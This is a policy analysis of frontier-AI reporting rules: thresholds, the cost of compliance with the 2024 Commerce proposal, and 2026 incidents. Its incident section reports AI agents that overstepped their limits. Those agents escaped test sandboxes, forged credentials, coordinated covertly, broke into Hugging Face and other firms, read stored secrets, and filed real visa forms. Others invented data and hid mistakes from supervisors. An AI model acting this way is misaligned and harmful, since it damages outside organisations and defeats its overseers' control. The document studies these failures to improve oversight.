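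Epoch AI (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the largest American developers by computing power. Most of the five have probably trained at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and perhaps a few other American companies have too. A federal reporting requirement at that threshold would cover roughly five to ten companies. The number of models is harder to estimate, but a reasonable guess is between 10 and 40.

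### Company size and research spending

The best argument for basing reporting requirements on the developer instead of the model is the small number of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because one failed process can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

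A company-level trigger would cover all of Anthropic's models, whether they were trained with more or fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It would also avoid having to decide what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. And it would work for information that isn't about any particular model, such as the theft of a training method or an employee's sabotage of the company's security.

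A revenue threshold can miss developers that a spending threshold would cover. A start-up might raise $3 billion and spend most of it on training before it sells anything. It would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers but above Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. A spending threshold also counts what a company plans to spend, so it can apply before the company spends the money.

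Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless thought generic developer-level thresholds were undesirable given the current state of AI. Company size is a crude guide to danger, since a company could spend $1 billion on mediocre models while a small team could distill a very capable one for a few million. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their trigger would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those models. They are less worried about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries to avoid it, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

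How serious the gap is depends on what officials are looking for. If they mainly want early notice of new abilities, they should concentrate on the best-funded companies, which usually develop them first. A biodefense agency has more reason to worry about small specialists. Biden's 2023 order reflected this concern by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general threshold.

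### Test results, internal use and large jumps

Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI to define frontier models by the abilities that make them risky, and to update the definition regularly. The NSA's classified hacking benchmark already works somewhat like this. Testing for risky abilities is the most direct way to sort models, and a good test would include o1-mini but exclude a large, harmless model.

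A reporting trigger based on dangerous test results is hard to apply because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger gives developers who do their own testing a reason not to look for those results. If officials do the testing, they need access to every model that might be covered, which is a bigger demand on developers than a report.

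The EU compromises by starting with a compute threshold and letting developers use test results to seek an exemption, which reduces the number of models covered unnecessarily. To catch models the threshold misses, the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. An American law could similarly let officials require a developer to report if its released model matches the leading ones on public tests. Officials could run these tests without the company's help, but only after release.

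Internal use makes sense as a trigger for reporting because a model can matter before it goes on sale, or even if it never does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first two could become triggers. For example, a report might be due when a developer first lets a model launch training runs without a person's approval. A broad internal-use trigger would be unworkable on its own because a great many companies let AI agents change their software, so it needs a separate rule about which developers it applies to.

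A large jump over the last reported model is the only one of these triggers that adjusts as the technology improves. The comparison has to be with the last *reported* model. Suppose a report is due after a gain of ten points on some test, and a developer releases three models that each gain four. None qualifies when compared with its immediate predecessor, but the third is 12 points ahead of the last reported model, so it triggers a report. The test also needs to leave room for improvement, because a model that already scores 95% cannot gain ten points. A company far behind its rivals can make a large gain that doesn't interest a security agency, so this trigger also works best on a short list of developers.

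| Trigger | When the developer knows | Typical missed case | Typical needless case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A small model distilled from a strong one | A large model well behind the frontier |
| Research spending | When it sets its budget | A capable model from a small team | A big spender with mediocre models |
| Tested capability | After someone tests the model | A danger nobody tested for | A high score that reflects practice on the test |
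| Internal use | When it changes what a model may do | A dangerous model that has few permissions in-house | Routine use of coding agents |
| Large jump | After testing, or earlier from a forecast | A dangerous ability that a general test does not measure | A weak developer catching up |

These triggers work better together because a law has to settle both who reports and when. The law could cover any developer with either high research spending or a training run above 10²⁶ operations, which would include both a start-up without revenue and a company that spends less but has one very large run. A covered developer could then have to report when it planned a large run, began a new kind of internal use or saw a jump in a model's abilities. Compute would serve as an initial screen, the use *Beyond Training* supports, and the exact threshold would matter much less. A small team with a distilled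 model would still avoid reporting until somebody noticed what the model could do.

### What no domestic trigger reaches

An American law cannot easily make a Chinese company report a training run in China. Congress could require reports from foreign developers that sell access to their models in the United States, but a developer that only publishes its weights does not need American customers. This leaves a large gap in reporting, since Stanford HAI counted 30 notable Chinese models in 2025, compared with 50 American ones.

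GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and no developer will see the logs. Someone who steals an American model's weights can also remove its safeguards and run it out of the developer's sight.

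An agency can download a published model's weights and test them without a report from the developer, but it lacks notice that the model is coming. Reports from American developers can partly make up for this. Suppose a company tells the government in January that its newest model can break into a type of industrial control system. If open models continue to trail by six or seven months, officials should expect one to have the same ability by about July or August. They can use that time to get the systems patched, even though they have no power over the developer that will publish the open model.

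## What reporting costs the companies

No measurement of what frontier AI reporting costs companies seems to be public, so the argument over the burden relies on estimates. The most detailed official estimate comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The proposal is still the best case to study, because it specified deadlines and estimated the hours reporting would take, and trade groups responded in detail.

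### The 2024 proposal

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models," general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. His authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. The act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of industry's capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce agency that also runs export controls, already used this power to survey other industries.

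BIS therefore had to justify its questions in terms of defense. It argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment would need these models, so the government had to know who was building them, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them. BIS also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

The bureau had already tested its questions in a mandatory survey, sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the survey as a pilot. By September, major developers and computing providers had sent initial responses, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024). A trade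 group's comments on the survey suggest the bureau asked about benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators, and when a company would "pause" development.

The proposed rule would have made such reporting regular:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. Companies would also report very large computing clusters.
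2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If anything was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a corrected version.
4. If BIS needed an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, and could ask for more.
5. A company with nothing new to report would send a statement of no activity. After seven of these in a row, it could stop until it had something to report.

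The questions would cover four subjects: training activities and how the company protected them; who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them; the results of tests in which staff try to make a model misbehave, and any fixes made; and other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The list was a minimum, so BIS could ask about anything else.

The notice itself would take minutes, but the follow-up could take most of a quarter. If BIS sent its questions a week after an April 15 notice, the answers would be due on May 22. If BIS took a week to find them incomplete, the company would have until June 12 to correct them. If BIS asked for clarification a week after that, the company would have until June 26 to reply. The next notice would be due 19 days later.

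### Hours and dollars

BIS estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year in total, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 places were filled, each company would spend

5,000 / 15 ≈ 333 hours a year.

At an assumed $200 an hour for a mix of engineers, lawyers and managers, that is about $67,000. The bureau did not show how it arrived at 5,000 hours, or say how long the January survey took.

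The figure does look low, at about 83 hours a quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the work would involve the people who manage computing infrastructure, build models, test them and forecast customers' computing needs, as well as the lawyers who support them. If these five groups split the 83 hours evenly, each would have about two working days, which isn't much for a technical answer that lawyers also have to approve. However, the Chamber was wrong to treat 333 hours as the maximum for each company. If the 5,000-hour total is right, 333 is the minimum, because each company's share would rise if there were fewer companies, reaching 1,000 hours with only five.

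CCIA, another trade group whose members include large technology companies, objected more strongly. Its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* stated that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. It cited "industry experience" but gave no figures. The Chamber referred to a survey of its members but did not publish the results. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), likewise cited its members' experience without a number. Some large companies had answered the January survey by then, so they could presumably have counted or estimated the hours. They apparently didn't, which is a reason to treat "vastly" with caution, though BIS had no better evidence for its own figure.

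For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first year's work under the rule. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official estimates tend to be too low, but for this rule one chatbot estimated less than the official figure and another was close to it. He also quotes an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who may not know much about training frontier models.

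Official estimates of paperwork are generally unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. A sensible check is whether the conclusion would change if the official figure were wrong by a factor of ten.

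| Assumption | Hours per company per year | Cost at $200 an hour | Share of a $200 million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total, 15 companies | 333 | $67,000 | 0.03% |
| Official total, five companies | 1,000 | $200,000 | 0.10% |
| Claude's estimate, reported by Rinehart | 1,140 | $228,000 | 0.11% |
| Ten times the official figure | 3,333 | $667,000 | 0.33% |

The $200 million is at the low end of the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for developing a leading system. For a large company, total computing spending is a more useful comparison. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's spending for the first half of 2026, which includes both training models and running them for customers. That comes to about $2 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic would spend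 the official estimate of $67,000 on computing in about two minutes, and the tenfold figure in about 19.

So even if the trade groups are right that BIS was far too optimistic about the cost, the paperwork would be a trivial expense for the companies the rule covered. It would matter more to a start-up that had raised just enough money for one large training run, a concern SIIA raised. But reporting would add only a third of one percent to the cost of training, which is unlikely to decide whether such a company survives.

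### What the trade groups wanted instead

CCIA asked for yearly or half-yearly reports, 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and a safer way to submit information than email. It also wanted companies to be able to confirm in one sentence that their cluster or model hadn't changed. SIIA also preferred a yearly or half-yearly schedule, while the Chamber wanted yearly reports only.

Yearly reports would defeat much of the purpose of advance notice. If a company reported each January on its plans for the next six months, it could decide in March to train a model from August to November, and officials would hear about it the following January. Half-yearly reports would cover the whole year, but a company could still plan and start a run between two of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) supported robust reporting and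 proposed that BIS match the schedule to the typical length of large training runs and require an extra report whenever something significant and unexpected happened. Half-yearly reports plus a short notice when plans change would probably give officials nearly as much information as quarterly reports, with about half the routine work.

The request for 60 days also seems reasonable for planned runs. If a company gives six months' notice, officials would still have its answers four months before the run begins. For test results on a finished model, 60 days could easily be too long.

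CCIA's objection to reporting by email is hard to dispute. The reports would cover upcoming training runs and how companies protect their weights, which foreign intelligence services would want to know. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately doesn't help if an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested an isolated system with strict access controls, perhaps modeled on a portal that CISA uses for security statements from software suppliers. Such a system would cost the companies almost nothing and would remove one of their better objections.

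### Costs that hours leave out

Delay can cost a company far more than paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $183 million a day. That is an upper limit on the revenue that a day's delay to a new model could cost, and a very generous one, because customers go on paying for the existing models. If a new model would raise revenue by 5% (an invented figure), a 30-day delay would cost

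0.05 × $183 million × 30 ≈ $270 million,

about 400 times the tenfold estimate for paperwork. Some of that revenue would only arrive later, and revenue is not profit. Even so, a month's delay would cost much more than any plausible number of forms.

The 2024 proposal would not have made companies wait for approval. The voluntary early-access program of June 2026 can delay the release of a model that is otherwise ready. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) concludes that the program reaches further than Biden's mandatory one, which did not encourage companies to share the models themselves. A company that cared only about reducing its burden could reasonably prefer mandatory reporting to voluntary testing.

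Paperwork requirements can cause delays, as American environmental law shows. Federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites a 2014 government report that put the cost of a statement at between $250,000 and $2 million, the same order of magnitude as the tenfold estimate for AI reporting. But the average statement took 1,675 days to complete, and the project has to wait for it. Congress could guard against similar delays in AI by stating that a company may train and release a model while officials are still reading its report.

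The cost of legal exposure is harder to estimate. Under the Defense Production Act, officials may not publish what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. CCIA and the Chamber still asked for an explicit exemption from public records requests. That exemption would not protect a company from officials acting on its answers. BIS runs export controls, which the Commerce Department used to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. A company that told BIS about a weakness in its safeguards would have been telling the officials best placed to stop its sales. That risk may well make lawyers spend longer on each sentence, and could explain part of the gap between BIS's estimate and the industry's.

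A leak could also harm a company more than the paperwork does, depending on what the company has written down. If someone steals a statement that a training run will begin in May, a rival learns the date, but a detailed account of how the company guards its weights could help a thief take the model itself. BIS asked about such protections under both of its first two subjects, so the risk depends more on how detailed the answers are than on how many questions there are.

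Finally, reporting takes up the time of people who might otherwise be making models safer. O'Keefe and Frazier call this an opportunity cost: the difference between what staff would have achieved in their most productive work and what they achieved by complying. The Chamber's list included the teams that test models for dangerous abilities. Take an invented company with 30 such people, who work 60,000 hours a year between them. If half of the tenfold estimate fell on them, they would lose

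1,667 / 60,000 ≈ 2.8%

of their time. That is tolerable over a year, but a 30-day deadline could fall in the weeks before a release, when those people are hardest to spare.

AI may reduce this burden. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to run evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and draft notices to regulators. They suggest that some rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. This condition seems unnecessary for a short report, because companies can already spare the hours, but it suits audits and other duties that require much more work. Easier drafting also encourages companies to send more text, and SIIA had already warned in 2024 that BIS might collect so much data that the information became less valuable. A senior employee would still have to decide whether a machine-written statement was true.

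### The same facts, several times over

A developer that sells its models widely would report to more than one government. BIS's questions about test results would have overlapped with California's transparency reports, but its questions about planned training runs would have been new.

Incidents would cause the most duplication. Suppose that in 2027 a model used inside a company deceives the people monitoring it, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The White House task force would expect to hear immediately, New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. The EU's AI Office might also want a report. The reporting periods don't all start at the same moment.

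A lenient law may also save companies very little when it overlaps with stricter ones. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California's SB 53 left out the annual audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that were in the vetoed SB 1047. But Illinois has since adopted both requirements, and New York has adopted the deadline. A company that operates in all three states must meet the strictest version of each requirement.

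SIIA asked BIS in 2024 to align its questions with the EU code, which was still being drafted. Aligning them would have been cheapest then. Each government has since settled on its own wording, and companies have presumably built their procedures around it.

### What compliance has cost so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, but neither California nor the large developers seem to have published what compliance costs those developers. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the added cost for those companies should be small, though this is a supporter's claim and Anthropic gave no figure. A developer that did not already publish a safety framework would have to spend more.

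The EU figures that people quote are forecasts. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. On a $200 million model that would be $34 million, about 50 times the tenfold estimate above. But the forecast is three years older than the final Act, and it includes more than reporting, since the Act also has rules on matters such as training data and record-keeping. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) looked specifically at general-purpose models, but it was also a forecast made before the Act was final.

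O'Keefe and Frazier's distinction between administrative and substantive costs helps explain why such estimates vary so much. Administrative costs come from producing paperwork, and substantive costs from changing the product. Safety and quality rules for nuclear plants are substantive, and by one estimate they raise the cost of a plant's concrete by 23% and its steel by 41%. Requiring a company to report how it guards its model weights is administrative, while ordering it to guard them better is substantive and could cost far more. Critics confuse the two when they use the 17% figure against a short report, and supporters make the opposite mistake if they quote $67,000 as the cost of a law that also requires audits or new safeguards.

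California could improve the evidence on this burden with little effort by asking each large developer to state once a year how many hours it spent on the report. Companies would have some reason to exaggerate, but officials could compare their answers.

### Too many questions, or unclear ones

Some costs grow with the number of questions, because somebody has to find each answer, write it down and get it approved. Other costs come from not knowing what must be reported, and these can be high even when the form is short. CCIA complained that "training run" was unclear and asked BIS to list activities that didn't count. The Chamber could not tell whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. BIS's fourth subject, "other information" about safety or security, has no obvious limit, so a cautious lawyer might search the whole company for anything that could qualify.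 Even companies outside a law's scope have to spend something to find that out. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises developers to start by analyzing whether the act applies to them.

The trade groups' requests were not entirely consistent. CCIA wanted surveys to be predictable and limited to essential facts. SIIA also wanted a narrower survey, but it asked for more open-ended questions so that companies could explain the context of their answers. Open-ended questions avoid misleading yes-or-no replies, but they take longer to answer and leave companies less sure how much to include. A fixed question with an optional box for comments might satisfy both groups.

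In a hypothetical example, a developer reports to each of four governments four times a year. For each report, its staff spend 60 hours gathering facts to answer ten questions, 20 hours getting the text approved, and 40 hours working out what the law's terms cover.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate forms | 16 × (60 + 20 + 40) | 1,920 |
| Four separate forms with half the questions | 16 × (30 + 20 + 40) | 1,440 |
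| One shared form, but four sets of definitions | 4 × (60 + 20) + 16 × 40 | 960 |
| One shared form and one set of definitions | 4 × (60 + 20 + 40) | 480 |

On these figures, a shared form saves twice as much as dropping half the questions, even if each government keeps its own definitions. Agreeing on definitions then halves the remaining burden. The numbers would differ in practice, but the ranking of these measures seems likely to hold for companies that report to several governments. For a company that reports to only one, a shared form saves nothing, and only clear definitions and fewer questions help.

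A shared form would also reduce legal risk, because a company that describes one event in four slightly different ways gives anyone suing it four accounts to compare. It would not shorten a delay in release, and it could make a leak worse, because a single stolen file would contain everything. More officials would read the same text, including some with the power to sue. A company might therefore accept a shared form for incidents but resist one for training plans. California's law already lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of its own, but it has no similar provision for the summaries on internal use.

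## What the incidents of 2026 show about early warning

The hours a company spends on incident reports are worthwhile only if officials hear about a problem while they can still act. Many of the dates from the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now public, and can be used to check whether officials heard in time.

A warning can reach a government late because the developer did not detect the event, because staff saw it but did not recognize that it mattered, or because the company decided to wait. A legal deadline can shorten a deliberate wait, but it does not improve detection, since it starts running only when somebody notices the event. It can also help staff recognize events that matter, but only if the law describes reportable events clearly enough for the engineer on call to identify one.

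### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident." Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a more capable research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage. The company's later technical report, by OpenAI, gives most of these dates:

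- May 26: Agents reached the internet without permission. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorized internet access and an agent using an improvised message board.
- June 26: Agents in a hacking evaluation took control of an internal server.
- June 27: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call responders advised that it did not have to stop.
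- July 5: After the server failed, staff found that agents had administrator access. They took the server offline, and evaluations resumed on July 7.
- July 8: Agents reached the internet again.
- July 11–13: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.
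- July 19: OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert.
- July 20: OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI told the public.

According to the published dates, OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face could not have told OpenAI on July 16, because it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. It helped confirm the link on July 20, when it reported finding the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. These dates don't support the claim by Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later.

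OpenAI's most harmful delay came before the intrusion. The June 27 alert came two weeks before it, and the July 5 discovery came six days before it. Both times, OpenAI detected something serious but did not recognize what the agents might do next. It concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. The six-day delay after the intrusion was a failure of detection, and OpenAI hardly delayed once it understood what had happened.

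If the law had required a notice within 72 hours whenever an agent got around its developer's limits, notice of the June 27 alert would have been due on June 30, 11 days before the intrusion. But OpenAI's responders knew more than any official would have learned from a short notice, and they let the test continue. An agency probably would not have judged the same facts more severely.

The July 5 discovery is a better case for reporting. The notice would have been due on July 8, and an administrator-level compromise is much harder to interpret as harmless. An official might have asked why hacking evaluations had already resumed, which could have prevented the intrusion. But OpenAI could also have reassured the official, since it thought it had blocked the routes the agents had used.

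A government might also have connected the two companies' problems sooner. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If OpenAI had reported the July 5 compromise, an official with both reports might have spotted the link up to four days before OpenAI did. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have helped OpenAI, whose agents were still attacking its internal systems. On July 19 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security tools.

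OpenAI does not mention notifying a government in its July 21 statement or in the technical report's table of key events, though it may have done so privately. As far as the public record shows, officials first heard of the breach from Hugging Face, the victim, which filed a complaint about an unknown attacker. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

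Hugging Face's announcement contained a useful warning for other defenders. When the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers, blocked them. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines and advised others to have one ready. A cybersecurity agency could pass this advice to hospitals and banks within a day. A report from OpenAI alone would not have included that advice, which is a good reason to collect reports from victims too.

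### Was it reportable in California?

California's SB 53, with its 15-day deadline, was already in force. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but suppose at least one exceeded the law's threshold.

Three of the law's four kinds of incident clearly do not apply, because nobody was hurt and nothing published suggests catastrophic losses. The fourth kind, a model's use of deception against its developer, has three conditions.

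The model must have used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents used forged credentials to gain administrator access, which is deceptive in an ordinary sense. A developer's controls consist largely of servers, so the objection a lawyer could raise, that the agents fooled a server and not anyone at OpenAI, seems weak.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking against practice targets, not to see whether agents would use forgery to get into its own systems.

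Finally, the episode must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight counts if it could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. But it also wrote that the agents' actions showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments," and it is easy to imagine such an attack costing more than the law's $1 billion threshold in some environments.

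The intrusion, one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, was probably reportable, but a company could have concluded otherwise in good faith. Even if OpenAI had accepted that it had to report, a report on the July 20 discovery would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the public announcement. If the reporting period had started on July 5, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

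No public record seems to show whether OpenAI reported the incident to California, or whether any company has reported anything under the law. The anonymized totals due in January may show that somebody reported an incident, but not who.

### Intrusions that went unnoticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Staff began the review on July 23 and by the next day had identified three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

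Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Nearly all of the delay came from late detection. At least 85 days passed between the earliest incident and its discovery, and another six passed before the public knew. Even a very strict reporting deadline of 72 hours would have informed a government by July 27, only three days before the public. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 8, nine days after publication.

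*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, explains why nobody noticed earlier. The company's push to improve security that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, and only six of them involved an intrusion. Had reviewers read a random 5% of those runs (an invented share), the chance of picking at least one of the six would have been

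1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

A reviewer would then have had to recognize what the transcript showed. The total rose to four incidents after Anthropic searched far more widely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

California's law would probably not have required a report on any of Anthropic's incidents, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic judged that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The law may therefore cover OpenAI's intrusion but not Anthropic's, although a hospital or bank would object equally to either model entering its systems.

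Anthropic's follow-up also shows how little an early report can contain. In July, the company could offer the open connection as a partial excuse, because Claude seemed to believe that it was in a simulation. Further testing weakened that excuse. When researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This finding matters more to a security agency than the original break-in, but it became public only on September 9, more than six weeks after the discovery. If a rule required only a first notice, companies would not have to report such later findings.

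Google's case is the best argument for a reporting deadline. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluator that Anthropic had also used. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm notified the relevant AI companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the intrusions on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

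Google learned of it after roughly two months, and the public about seven weeks later. Google contacted the affected companies itself, and part of the second delay may have been to give them time to repair their systems. Google may also have told officials privately. If it did not, they would have known roughly seven weeks earlier under a 72-hour reporting rule.

It is less clear how officials could have used that information. The misconfiguration was already public by July 30, and Irregular says it had fixed the known problems weeks before Google's confirmation. Learning that Gemini had done much the same as Claude would mainly have shown officials that the fault affected more than one company. Irregular was better placed to report that than any developer, because it had run the tests for several of them. But SB 53 requires only developers to report, so an evaluator that finds the same fault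 in four companies' tests has no duty to tell the state.

The summer's discoveries also spread quickly once OpenAI went public on July 21. Anthropic began its review two days later and told Irregular about the fault on July 27. Irregular had notified the other companies by the end of the month. Much of this happened because competitors could read OpenAI's account. A confidential report to an agency would have helped them only if the agency had passed on a warning. If OpenAI had published its May or June findings, Anthropic might have checked its own tests a month or more sooner.

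### The visa applications

The visa case affected part of the government itself. An Anthropic model submitted one application through the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had not processed any of them when the submissions were discovered. Tests also led to a made-up homicide report that reached authorities in Philadelphia. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the visa applications were incomplete and that the model submitted them after practice versions of the site failed to load.

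Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the behavior public on October 9. By then the company had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Anthropic either missed the application in May or saw it and did not prevent the 19 applications in August. A reporting deadline would not have helped if the company missed the first application, but a rule on near misses might have helped if it saw the application and thought it too trivial to mention.

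SB 53 clearly did not apply, because an incomplete visa form injures nobody and poses no catastrophic risk. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than its July incidents. Yet they prompted the White House's October directive to disclose incidents immediately, while the July intrusions had led to no comparable demand. Cross reports that officials called the directive "not optional." Embarrassment at receiving the forms may have contributed, but so may timing, since the White House had created its AI task force only on October 4.

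| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's hacking tests | Google's hacking tests | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 11–13 | From April | May | May and August |
| Developer knew | July 20; warning signs from May | July 24 | Late July | By October 9 |
| Victim knew | By July 16 | From July 27 | By September 18 | By October 9 |
| Government told | By July 16, by the victim | No notice made public in July | No notice made public | By October 9, by Anthropic |
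| Public told | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | July 30 | September 18 | October 9 |
| Reportable under SB 53 | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Main cause of delay | Recognition | Detection | Detection, then a wait | Detection or recognition |

### OpenAI's reporting framework

The clearest case of a company failing to disclose an incident came to light in September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their discovery of about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned wiki for German software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

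OpenAI published those rules on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment means a model's goals or actions depart from what people intended. The framework covers how OpenAI tracks, investigates and discloses such cases, which makes it much broader than SB 53. OpenAI also published six examples in which, according to Wheatley, agents invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid their mistakes from the people supervising them. These kinds of misalignment can occur without an injury or even an outside victim.

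The framework is voluntary and the reports go to the public, so an agency learns about a case when everyone else does, unless OpenAI tells it separately. The six examples came from the previous six months, so if they were spread evenly, they were about three months old on average. Information that old is useful to researchers and lawmakers but too late for anyone trying to stop an incident in progress.

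OpenAI's changes inside the company may do more for early warning. On the day it published the framework, it was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, noted. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI listed behaviors that may require staff to alert senior colleagues:

- an attempt to get around a boundary;
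- unauthorized coordination between agents or between separate runs;
- getting around another company's security controls.

These behaviors are much easier to recognize than a "materially increased catastrophic risk." The June 27 alert would have qualified, because agents were already leaving each other messages and using the server to get around the network's limits. If the rule had existed then, someone senior might have stopped the test two weeks before the intrusion, without government involvement. OpenAI also wants to settle in advance who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems or notify affected parties. Its list doesn't include telling a government, but that could be added in one line.

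A law could use OpenAI's three behaviors as reporting triggers. They would produce many more reports than SB 53's definition, because agents that get stuck on a task often try to get around the obstacle. An agency would probably want immediate notice only when an agent succeeded, and a periodic count of failed attempts.

### What an incident cannot warn about

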